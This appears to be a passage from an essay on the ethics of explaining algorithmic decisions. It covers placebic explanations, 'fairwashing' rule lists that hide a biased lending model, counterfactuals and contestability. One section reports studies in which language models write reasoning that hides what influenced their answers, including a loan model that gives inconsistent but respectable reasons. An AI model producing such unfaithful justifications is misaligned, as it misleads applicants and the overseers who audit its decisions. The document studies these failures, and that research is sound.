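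Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother with a diet app. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, for instance that the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs. The other ten saw empty ones, such as a request for the same details "because the algorithm takes them into account". Two of the ten who saw no explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Eight of the ten who saw empty explanations agreed that these had made the algorithm's workings more understandable.

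The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other two groups did. However, the "empty" text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. All 30 participants had a background in IT, and the groups of ten were even smaller than Langer's.

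The German experiment with 4,250 people provides better evidence, although its designers were studying something else. Saying that a refusal followed the "applicable regulations" tells the reader almost nothing. Yet when an official made the decision, this phrase raised ratings nearly half as much as the fullest individual reasons did, and when a machine decided, it raised them about a quarter as much. So a phrase that only sounds like a reason seems to increase perceived fairness somewhat, though considerably less than a real reason does.

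Bad explanations can also backfire. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,473 Americans, found that explaining how a system produced its warning labels did not make people trust the labels more. People can probably recognise an explanation that looks wrong, but a false one that looks fine is harder to recognise.

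### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how an organisation could produce such explanations systematically. They use the term for promoting a false impression that a model respects some ethical value. Suppose a lender's learned model favours men, and a group of refused applicants demands to know the rules. The lender takes these applicants' files and the model's decisions about them, and searches for a short list of if-then rules that gives the same results. An ordinary search would look for a list that is accurate and short. The researchers' program, LaundryML, also looks for one that seems fair, by making this total as small as possible:

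(1 − β) × errors + β × gap + λ × length

"Errors" is how often the list disagrees with the model, "gap" is the difference between the shares of men and women who get a favourable result under the list, and "length" is the number of rules. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair and less on being accurate, while λ penalises long lists. In the experiments, the program produced 50 lists at each setting, and a dishonest lender could publish whichever it liked best.

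One test used US census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The model's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. The best list cut this gap to 5.8 points and matched the model's predictions for 91 percent of people. An auditing tool ranked being male as the second most important input to the original model and the least important input to the list. The results were less convincing for a model that predicted reoffending from Florida criminal records. The list cut the racial gap from 17 points to 8, but it failed to match about a quarter of the model's decisions, which anyone who compared the two would notice.

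Deceiving one person at a time is easier, because the explanation only has to match the model's decision for that person. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, all from parts of the data where it treated men and women unequally. For every one of them, the program found a list of rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women with similar records. A woman who received such a list could apply it to her own file, get the same answer, and reasonably conclude that her sex had nothing to do with the decision.

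Complainants could compare their lists and notice that the rules differ. But a single list given to everyone may still match the decisions fairly well. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that fair-looking lists could also rationalise decisions about people outside the group they were made for, and concluded that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice. High agreement with a model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

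Selbst and Barocas also warn that interactive tools, which let people change their details and watch the result change, may placate people. Moving a slider from one missed payment to none gives an applicant a sense of control, much as commenting on a fixed target did for the students. If the lender has connected the slider to a laundered list of rules, the applicant learns nothing about the model, however long they experiment. A tool connected to the real model is more useful, but riskier for a dishonest lender, because an applicant might change the postcode and see a refusal turn into an approval.

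### Sam and the two thresholds

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people need a justification, which can be good even if it does not match how the model decided. They reject the general principle behind the objection most people would make to fairwashed explanations, which is that the explanations are false.

Muralidharan and Savulescu respond directly to Selbst and Barocas, who connected procedural justice with autonomy and respect. They take the underlying worry to be that a decision may seem arbitrary to the person it affects. Someone who understands why a decision is correct can no longer find it arbitrary. So they imagine a bank with two programs. The first recommends approving or refusing each loan, but nobody can follow how it works. The second writes an argument for why the recommendation is correct, and a banker reads it and decides.

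They test this on a hard case of their own. Sam, who is black, has a credit score of 680. The bank refuses him, and the second program explains that his score is below 720 and his income is in a certain bracket. But the first program is racist, and its threshold for similar white applicants is 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, since banks can reasonably differ about risk. The banker agrees with each recommendation as it comes and may not remember what the program recommended for the last applicant.

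Muralidharan and Savulescu accept that the bank treats Sam unjustly but deny that revealing the model's workings is the remedy. They argue that unequal treatment is a pattern across many decisions, so somebody has to look at many decisions anyway. Finding race among the model's inputs also wouldn't prove that the procedure was unfair. Past injustice has affected black Americans' savings and investments in ways that a bank can't fully measure, so race may help predict default even in a model that doesn't overestimate anyone's risk. They would have auditors check whether the bank's justifications are sound and consistent with one another. An auditor who compared Sam's 720 with a white applicant's 660 would see the problem without examining how the model works.

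Muralidharan and Savulescu also argue that fairness depends on how the banker decides, not on how the algorithm does. In their second case, a bank refuses Shyam, an Indian applicant with a score of 680, because its stated rule requires 700 from everyone. The algorithm secretly required 710 from Indian applicants, but by chance none of them scored between 700 and 710. Every decision therefore followed the stated rule, and the banker made it for the stated reason. If an Indian applicant had scored 705, the banker would have seen that the algorithm's recommendation to refuse made no sense and could have approved the loan. Muralidharan and Savulescu think it would be odd to call the bank's treatment of Shyam unfair, and they point out that nobody reads the minds of human loan officers to check their motives either.

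The judgment about Shyam is plausible, but it doesn't show that unfaithful explanations are acceptable. Shyam's banker follows the 700 rule and would have overruled the algorithm to keep to it, so "Your score was below 700" is a faithful explanation of the banker's decision, however the algorithm reached its recommendation. Sam's banker has no such rule and accepts 720 for one applicant and 660 for the next, so the sentence about 720 describes neither how the algorithm worked nor how the banker decided. Together, the cases suggest that an explanation should be faithful to whoever or whatever made the decision. That is the banker if the banker really decides, and the model if it decides alone or the banker signs whatever appears on the screen. Muralidharan and Savulescu define algorithmic decisions as recommendations that a human may accept or reject, so their argument isn't meant to cover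 a bank where the model decides alone.

Their reply partly succeeds as a way of catching discrimination. They are right that a true account of one refusal can leave a pattern hidden, and that auditors should look at many cases. But a faithful account of Sam's refusal would at least show that the bank would have approved the same application from a white applicant. Sam might hear that race is a statistically valid predictor, and he could then dispute whether that is a good enough reason. With the sentence about 720, he doesn't know there is anything to dispute. Comparing justifications also works only if they are easy to compare. A program that writes freely could tell Sam that his score was too low, another black applicant that her job was too new, and a third that his savings were too small. These reasons don't contradict each other, so an auditor would have to check each stated rule against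 the decisions about everyone else.

The reply does not answer the argument from respect. A good audit might get Sam his loan a year later, but the bank has still told him that he fell short of a standard it does not have, and he may have believed it. The sixth step of that argument rules this out, because it requires an organisation to give the reasons on which it acted. The comparison with loan officers doesn't help much either. People accept not knowing a loan officer's motives because they have no good way to find out, whereas anyone with access to the software can run Sam's application again with his race changed.

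### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make this question more urgent because they can write a fluent argument for almost any decision. Many of them also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not show how they reached the answer, but people can easily read it that way.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by giving it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether that influence is disclosed in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports 2025 disclosure rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download,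 using 498 questions. Their disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

So written reasoning can be much more faithful than the first results suggested, at least on exam questions. But Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 percent of their preliminary reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the admission, though the gap might also arise because final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a refused applicant would normally receive only the final answer.

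In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to Sam's case. They had seven language models decide on job, loan and university applications, using pairs of applications that were identical except for one characteristic. They counted a characteristic as an unmentioned influence if it systematically changed a model's decisions but the model rarely gave it as a reason.

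In a test with 2,500 invented loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion influenced Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped between two versions of an application, only 12.4 percent of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first version on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. It approved the second, which had the same debts and income, on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debts. Like Sam in the philosopher's hypothetical case, this real model applied two standards to the same number, and it gave a respectable reason each time.

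The effects were small, mostly 3 to 5 percentage points in the hiring test, where they often favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not, and the models openly cited many of the other characteristics the researchers tested. Still, a loan officer who read either response alone would have found nothing wrong with it. The researchers could see the problem only because they had both versions, and a real applicant submits just one. To catch it, auditors have to rerun the model on altered applications, because reading its justifications would not be enough.

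None of this applies to a program that writes reasons for another model's decision. Unless the lender gives the program information about what determined that decision, the reasons it writes can be correct only by luck.

### Does a person have to give the reasons?

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues on AUSPUBLAW that for many government decisions, people are entitled to reasons from a human who has thought about their arguments. He makes an exception for simple or low-stakes decisions. A driver caught on camera running a red light needs only a description of what happened, and software can handle fishing licences if people can appeal to someone.

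Pasquale's main example of the danger is Nevada's plan for appeals over unemployment benefits. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and documents, then recommends a ruling with an analysis. A human referee reviews and signs the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Because courts generally cannot replace a referee's view of the facts with their own, a claimant might be stuck with a mistake that no person really considered.

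Pasquale draws a stricter standard from an Australian case about a development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. The law required a government minister to consider the public's submissions, but he had relied on a summary. Justice Burchett, one of the judges, wrote that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Assistants could help him find out what the submissions contained, but he could not simply adopt their view of the arguments' merits.

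The reasons a person gives may not be the real ones either, since people also hide their motives and sometimes don't know them. But a person can, like Shyam's banker, believe the stated reason and be willing to act on it against the software's advice. That takes time, and five minutes is not long to absorb a hearing, let alone to disagree with a finished ruling. It is also hard to verify afterwards that someone exercised this judgment. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials and doubted that anyone could say exactly what rubber-stamping is or prove that it had happened. Nevada does plan one useful check, which is to investigate whenever a referee disagrees with the tool. If referees almost never disagreed, officials could include some deliberately faulty rulings and count how many the referees signed.

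## What must an explanation contain to help people act?

A claimant who can't say what the software got wrong gains little from a referee who is willing to overrule it. The empowerment rationale starts from the claimant's need for information they can act on. It covers both recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, and contestation, which means challenging the decision already made. The hypothetical loan applicant, who scored 80 and needed 100, could seek recourse by earning more, or contest the refusal by proving that the payment the lender counted as missed had arrived on time.

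Huang and Grote point out that recourse and contestation put the applicant in different relationships with the lender. Someone seeking recourse assumes the refusal was sound and the lender's advice is honest. Someone contesting a refusal suspects a mistake, and the lender may not want them to find it, since the lender could then lose public trust or face legal liability. The explanation a lender is most willing to give may therefore help only with recourse.

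### The nearest approval

The standard tool for recourse is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain a decision without revealing how the model works, and hoped it would also help people contest decisions. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

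To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered application, x′, that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and that the model f approves:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approval

The search needs a definition of distance, because dollars, years and missed payments come in different units. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input k by a typical spread, s, and add up the results:

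d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ

Their measure of spread is the median distance between people's values and the median value. Suppose that among this lender's applicants the spread is $20,000 for income, 5 years for time at an address and 1 for missed payments. The applicant is 20 points short. An extra $10,000 of income would add exactly 20 points. Two more years at the address would also add 20, and a clean payment record would add 30.

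| Change | Distance if income spread is $20,000 | Distance if income spread is $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 more income | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |
| 2 more years at the address | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 |
| No missed payment | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

With the smaller income spread, the nearest change that would get the applicant approved is two more years at the address, so the lender puts that in its letter.

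Adding up the distances without squaring them, as Wachter and colleagues do, tends to produce advice about one or two inputs. If the lender squared each distance first, the nearest approval would combine $3,200 more income, one more year at the address and 0.12 fewer missed payments, and nobody can reduce their missed payments by 0.12. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 or −0.4.

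They then restricted the race variable to 0 or 1. For both Black students among their five examples, the smallest change that would produce an average prediction included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students never included a change of race, although the same network made the predictions. So a counterfactual that leaves race out is not evidence that race didn't matter.

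### Why the nearest change may be bad advice

If the spread of applicants' incomes is $40,000 instead of $20,000, the nearest change that would get this applicant approved switches from two more years at the address to $10,000 more income. The applicant, the formula and the cut-off are the same. Only the other applicants' incomes differ, and those don't affect what this applicant can manage.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call this kind of scaling "somewhat arbitrary" for someone who has to act on the result. The spread shows how much people differ in income, but not how hard it is for any of them to earn more. An applicant who expects a promotion next month would rather hear about income, and one whose landlord is selling the building can't choose to stay two more years. Barocas and colleagues would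 prefer to measure distance by the money, effort or time a change takes, but these vary from person to person and the lender rarely knows them.

Their article identifies other easily overlooked assumptions, including that people can change one input while everything else stays the same. Suppose the applicant learns that $10,000 more income would be enough, and takes a job in another city that pays exactly that much more. Their time at the address falls to zero, and the new score is 100 + 0 − 30 = 70, lower than before. They would now need an income of $65,000. Staying put for one year and getting a $5,000 raise would have brought the score to exactly 100, but the applicant could not have learned this from either of the lender's single-input suggestions. An applicant who hears only about income may not know that time at the address counts.

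Another assumption is that a recommended change affects only the loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance, and whose lender recommends staying longer in their current job. Staying would help with the loan but might harm the person's other interests.

Lenders also retrain their models, so an applicant who spends two years following the advice may be refused again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the recommended change within a set period. Even if the model stays the same, a change in the right direction can lower an applicant's score. On the old credit scorecard that gave 39 points to people who had just moved in, someone who stayed for six months dropped to 30. Lenders usually set the interest rate as well as deciding whether to lend, so an applicant might work towards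 an expensive loan without learning that a different change would have led to a cheap one, and the lender profits from the confusion.

A lender could give better advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on applicants' lives to respect their choices. People tell lawyers equally private things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Barocas and colleagues think it is worth exploring a similar duty for organisations that explain decisions.

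The simpler remedy is to offer several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. Companies may resist because each one reveals something about the model. Anyone told that either $10,000 more income or two more years at an address would have changed the decision can work out that the lender treats a year at an address as worth $5,000 of income. But the applicant could use that figure to plan a combination of changes. Even with a choice of counterfactuals, the applicant still has to do all the adapting, which was Selbst and Barocas's complaint about recourse.

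### What counted most against the applicant

Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with "principal reasons", the main factors that American lenders must name when they refuse credit. One accepted way to find these factors is to see where the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. If the average applicant earns $50,000, this method gives the missed payment as the invented applicant's principal reason. The counterfactual with the $20,000 spread is about the address, which counted least against the applicant, so a lender that sent only this counterfactual would not mention the missed payment.

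Barocas and colleagues connect the two kinds of explanation to different ideas of respect. Principal reasons fit procedural justice, since people deserve to know which factors dominated the decision even if they can't change those factors. Giving counterfactuals respects people's autonomy by showing them how their choices affect their results. A lender can give both kinds of explanation, but if it has room for only one sentence, it has to decide which kind of respect it owes the applicant.

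### Errors that a counterfactual misses

Suppose the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake. The applicant most needs to know that a missed payment is on file, but the nearest counterfactual is about the address. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would help her only if it happened to give the limit for that ratio, because she could then calculate that she was already below it. Huang and Grote think the bank should show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct. This takes less work than generating counterfactuals, and it doesn't depend on guessing where the error is.

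Counterfactuals are better at revealing discrimination, provided the person gets the right one. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, and he could act on it. But only the counterfactual about race gives him grounds for a complaint, and an employer that can choose will probably send him the one about experience. Advice for recourse has to leave out things people can't change, such as race and age, which are often the things that matter for contestation. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be relied on for both recourse and contestation.

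Testing one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten characteristics that should not count, and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital whose model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not predict this if he weren't vegan. This pattern makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so that reason doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

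Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model. Kenji could ask what would have happened if he were white, and the employer would have less power to choose which facts he sees. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. Since people often don't know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who know the law and statistics. They would help people work out what to ask, as a good doctor does for a patient with an unexplained headache.

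This would cost much more than an automatic letter, and it could help well-off people learn to game the model. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. But their standard for success is fairly modest, since the information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

### Wrong by the lender's own standards

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should be enough to overturn a decision. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A lender, for example, wants to approve people who would repay. It can't know who they are, so it approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold, τ. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's real characteristics,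 x. The model only estimates this probability, possibly from faulty records. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish several grounds for challenging a refusal.

| The refusal is | if | Example with τ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normatively contestable | y = 1 | This applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | p(x) > τ | People like this applicant repay 80 percent of the time, but the model estimated 60 percent |
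| Somewhere contestable | the model decides wrongly about some application close to x | The model wrongly approves a neighbour with a very similar record |

They prove that a counterfactual, even combined with sound common sense, establishes only the weakest of these. The applicant might object that someone with two more years at an address is so similar that the lender should treat them the same way. If the applicant is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the other person. A small difference can also matter, as it does between applicants aged 17 and 18, because only the older one can legally sign.

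Other evidence can give people stronger grounds for contesting a decision. If a loan applicant proves that a recorded fact is wrong and can rerun the model with the correct one, the result may show that the lender should have approved the loan. Facts that the model didn't use can also overturn a decision, as when a student accused of cheating produces early drafts of the essay.

Freiesleben and colleagues also propose that lenders report how much equally good models disagree. Developers could usually have trained many models that perform about as well, for instance by changing a setting they had chosen arbitrarily. Suppose that out of 100 such models, 30 would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picks one at random has at least a 30 percent chance of picking a wrong one. This is a good reason to review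 the case, but I would not treat it as proof of a mistake, because the 70 models that refuse may be right.

These definitions don't cover Kenji's complaint. If race helped predict who would do well in a job, a rejection based on race could be correct by the employer's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside challenges to those standards, so if a duty to explain followed only their definitions, it would leave out one of the main reasons people contest decisions.

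### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes an influential argument that people have a right to this kind of help. Vredenburgh starts from the view that a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

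The interest in this case is informed self-advocacy. For this, people need to be able to influence the rules by telling decision-makers what matters to them, and to adjust to existing rules to reach their goals, which includes recourse. They also need to be able to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Vredenburgh calls this last ability accountability, but it is mostly contestation.

Vredenburgh thinks this interest is especially important in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and private institutions that distribute things too valuable to do without. The people in charge may abuse their power or not know what others need. Such an institution is legitimate and fair only if those subject to it can adjust to its rules and correct its mistakes, and they can't do either without knowing the rules.

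Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing, though easier to provide than an explanation, is not enough for most people to contest a decision. For example, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people don't have a father who is a lawyer, and would not have known how to interpret a red score. To contest the decision, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

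Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of information instead of a counterfactual. To influence or contest a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need to know what generally brings about the result the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. Knowing this would not lead them to make irrelevant changes, such as installing a web browser. Neither kind of information has to describe how the model processed a particular application, which makes both easier to provide. A lender could keep a complex model and explain it with simpler, approximate rules, and experts would help people use these explanations free of charge.

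An explanation of a system's general rule can be enough to help people act. The Australian government used an algorithm to decide whether people had received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, so many people with seasonal or irregular work received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

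Buijsman classes self-advocacy as a procedural reason for explanations. There is a good case for this, since Vredenburgh objects that the institution is unfair even if it would have reached the same result anyway. But Vredenburgh works out what an explanation must contain by asking what would help people act. Vredenburgh therefore gives a procedural reason why institutions owe people explanations, but the purpose of those explanations is to empower people.

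The argument from self-advocacy still differs from the argument from respect. A free advocate could inspect the applicant's file, correct any errors and give sound advice about what to do next without ever passing on the lender's reasons. This would protect much of the applicant's interest in self-advocacy. But if respect requires the lender to give the applicant its reasons, the lender would still owe them.

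### When people discover the criteria as they go

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. They say an explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it. But in some decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance, and people have to discover them along the way. They argue that reliability and verifiability then conflict with accuracy, whether a person or an AI system decides.

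A theatre board choosing an artistic director, for example, may not know what it is looking for until it has met the candidates. If it had to give every rejected candidate reasons that an outsider could check, it might rely on things that are easy to check, such as years of experience, and choose a worse director.

The objection is less convincing for loans, where the lender knows it wants to predict repayment. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. These results are more relevant to lending than to the theatre, because the difficulty in the theatre case is deciding what to measure.

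Vredenburgh could also reply that approximate rules are enough, but rougher rules are less reliable, and an applicant who follows a misleading rule may be worse off than one who has none. Vredenburgh accepts that accuracy must sometimes be sacrificed. When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or things people are entitled to, the right to explanation excludes models so opaque that people can't learn how to comply. More abstract explanations may be enough for systems that distribute other benefits.

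Cordasco and Véliz think that legality, fairness and trust can still require organisations to give full explanations. If they are right, the empowerment rationale applies in fewer cases, but a duty based on fair treatment could remain.

### Nothing to change and nothing to challenge

If a lender correctly refuses an applicant because of a past bankruptcy, and the applicant never wants to borrow again, they have no use for recourse or contestation. An explanation still lets them check for a mistake, even if they find none. People also don't normally lose rights they have no use for. People who never join anything still have freedom of association, one of Vredenburgh's examples of a right.

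But suppose an independent reviewer checks every refusal, and the lender sends explanations only to people who could appeal or improve their chances. If the reviewer is good enough, nobody is denied an explanation they could have used. The bankrupt applicant, who can do neither, gets a one-line refusal, and there is little reason to object to this under the empowerment rationale.

An explanation designed for recourse could leave this applicant worse informed. Suppose the lender takes 200 points off bankrupt applicants' scores instead of refusing them automatically, which would leave the invented applicant with −120 points. A program that looks only for things people can change would report that the lender would have approved the loan after 22 more years at the same address, or with $110,000 more income. Both statements would be true, but they would leave out the bankruptcy. Barocas and colleagues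 observe that when the aim is to give principal reasons, the factors that are hard or impossible to change may be the ones to disclose.

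## Does accountability require explanations?

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a regulator might ask the invented lender to justify deducting 200 points for a past bankruptcy, and the lender might produce its records of defaults. The regulator could then ask whether a bankruptcy from fifteen years ago still predicts default and, if the answer is poor, order the lender to change the formula or pay a fine.

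A lender that only posted its formula online would be open but not accountable, because nobody could make it answer questions or change anything. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats giving reasons as only the first step, which may be followed by debate and then by good or bad consequences for the actor.

By this definition, accountability requires explanations, because the actor must explain its own conduct. The lender chose the data, set the cut-off and kept using the model after people complained. It can explain these decisions without showing how the model turned one application into a score. Most of the disagreement is about whether it must show that too.

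### Answering to someone other than the applicant

A forum can be a court, a regulator or the public, and Bovens even allows it to be God or one's own conscience. It need not include the applicant whom the lender refused. Under the argument from respect, by contrast, the lender owes its reasons to that applicant and can't meet the duty by giving them to somebody else.

The forum also usually judges a whole system. A regulator that wants to know whether the lender treats bankrupt people reasonably will look at the rule, how many of them it affects and how often such people default. It would learn very little from one applicant's letter. Courts are a partial exception because they often rule on a single refusal, though the evidence may still come from many others. The applicant wants to know why their own application was refused, and statistics about other people would be a strange answer to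 that question.

Accountability and respect both require faithful explanations, but for different reasons. A forum that receives a false account can't judge what actually happened. If the lender says that it counts only recent bankruptcies when it counts all of them, the regulator may approve a rule that nobody uses. The same lie disrespects the applicant who hears it, even if it misleads no regulator. Accountability therefore needs more checking than respect does. A regulator that can demand the files and run the model itself would be foolish to rely on the lender's good faith. An applicant who hears the true reason has received most of what respect requires, even if they have to take it on trust.

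### When the applicant is the judge

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) uses nearly the same definition of accountability but makes the applicant the forum. In its example, a bank's system turns down an application, the applicant demands a justification, and the bank describes how the system works and why it suits the purpose. If the applicant rejects this account, the bank may need to have a human reconsider the application, or may face some penalty.

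Accountability and procedural justice therefore can't be distinguished by audience alone. In Binns's example, they differ because the customer's verdict can have an effect. If it couldn't, the customer would receive an explanation but would not be holding anyone to account. Under the argument from respect, people are owed reasons either way, which is why it covers the bankrupt applicant.

Giving applicants this power raises the question of whose standards should decide. If the bank's own standards do, accountability becomes a formality that approves its system. Under the customer's standards, someone who distrusts all statistics could reject even a very careful lender. Binns's answer is public reason, the idea in political philosophy that the rules people impose on one another should rest on grounds that all reasonable members of a society could accept. In an example Binns borrows from the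 philosopher David Estlund, a government may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the Pope has direct access to God's will.

A lender that follows this idea can appeal to its default records, its error rates and the steps it took to avoid discrimination. The idea also limits what people can complain about. Binns imagines tenants whom landlords used to favour because of their religion. If a rental agency removes this bias from its scoring system, these tenants will find it harder to get a flat, but others don't have to accept their complaint.

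Correlations are harder to justify. Binns mentions online lenders that noted how fast applicants scrolled through the website and whether they used capital letters correctly. Some people think only causes are a legitimate basis for decisions, and Binns suggests asking whether a claim about causes is what John Rawls called a "plain truth", one that citizens generally accept. This test might help a lender defend counting missed payments. It helps less with capital letters, because two people can agree about who repays and still disagree over whether capitalization is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Binns calls public reason a partial answer, which seems right, because it excludes some bad justifications but doesn't settle how good the remaining ones have to be.

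Binns doesn't require the model to be intelligible. If a bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, people may decide that the bank's justification fails by default. But sometimes a system's goal matters more than its workings. Someone judging a search engine may care more about whether it favours popular results or authentic ones than about exactly how it finds them.

### Explanations within the organisation

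A real lender seldom has one person who can answer for everything. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* divides the work among three roles. Agenda setters decide what a system is for, rulemakers turn that purpose into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. At the invented lender, these might be the directors, the team that builds the formula, and the loan officers. In government, the public is the ultimate agenda setter.

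These groups need explanations from one another long before anyone writes to an applicant. Directors need to know what raises an applicant's score to tell whether the formula serves their goal. Loan officers may need to know even more, depending on their instructions. Strandburg compares two legal rules. A judge can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit without knowing the reason for it. But American judges may depart from the sentence that federal guidelines recommend, and they can't sensibly decide whether to do so without understanding the basis for the recommendation. A loan officer who receives a score of 80 and is told to use their own judgment has the same difficulty.

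The developers of an opaque model can still say which parts of the decision they automated, which inputs they used, what outcome they trained the model to predict and how staff should combine its output with other information. They can also record where the data came from and how they tested the model, similar to the documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend. Outsiders can learn a lot from such a record. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person would commit a serious crime, but the available data may show only arrests, for any crime. Anyone who reads the definition of the outcome can object to this mismatch without looking inside the model.

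Explaining such choices also improves them, because people notice gaps in their reasoning when they have to set it out. Strandburg warns that buying models from outside firms under confidentiality agreements, as many organisations do, weakens this effect, because the people who must answer for a system may never have seen the reasons behind it. A lender that hasn't seen those reasons can't be fully accountable for its formula, even if the formula is simple.

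One gap in a record is harder to fill, because the record doesn't cover cases unlike those in the data. People can read an ordinary rule and imagine where it will go wrong. The pneumonia research shows how much this can matter. The researchers had a neural network that performed very well in tests and a less accurate model that people could read. They noticed the misleading link between asthma and safety only when they studied the readable model. Doctors on the project knew how hospitals treat asthma and could in principle have predicted the problem, but they did not. The network had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data, and it might have learned other dangerous ones that never appeared in the readable model.

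This case is the best evidence in Strandburg's article that accountability sometimes requires a logic explanation. Good test results and a full description of the data would not have revealed the error. But it is one case, and the remedy was for experts to read the rule before anyone used it, which did not require explaining anything to a patient.

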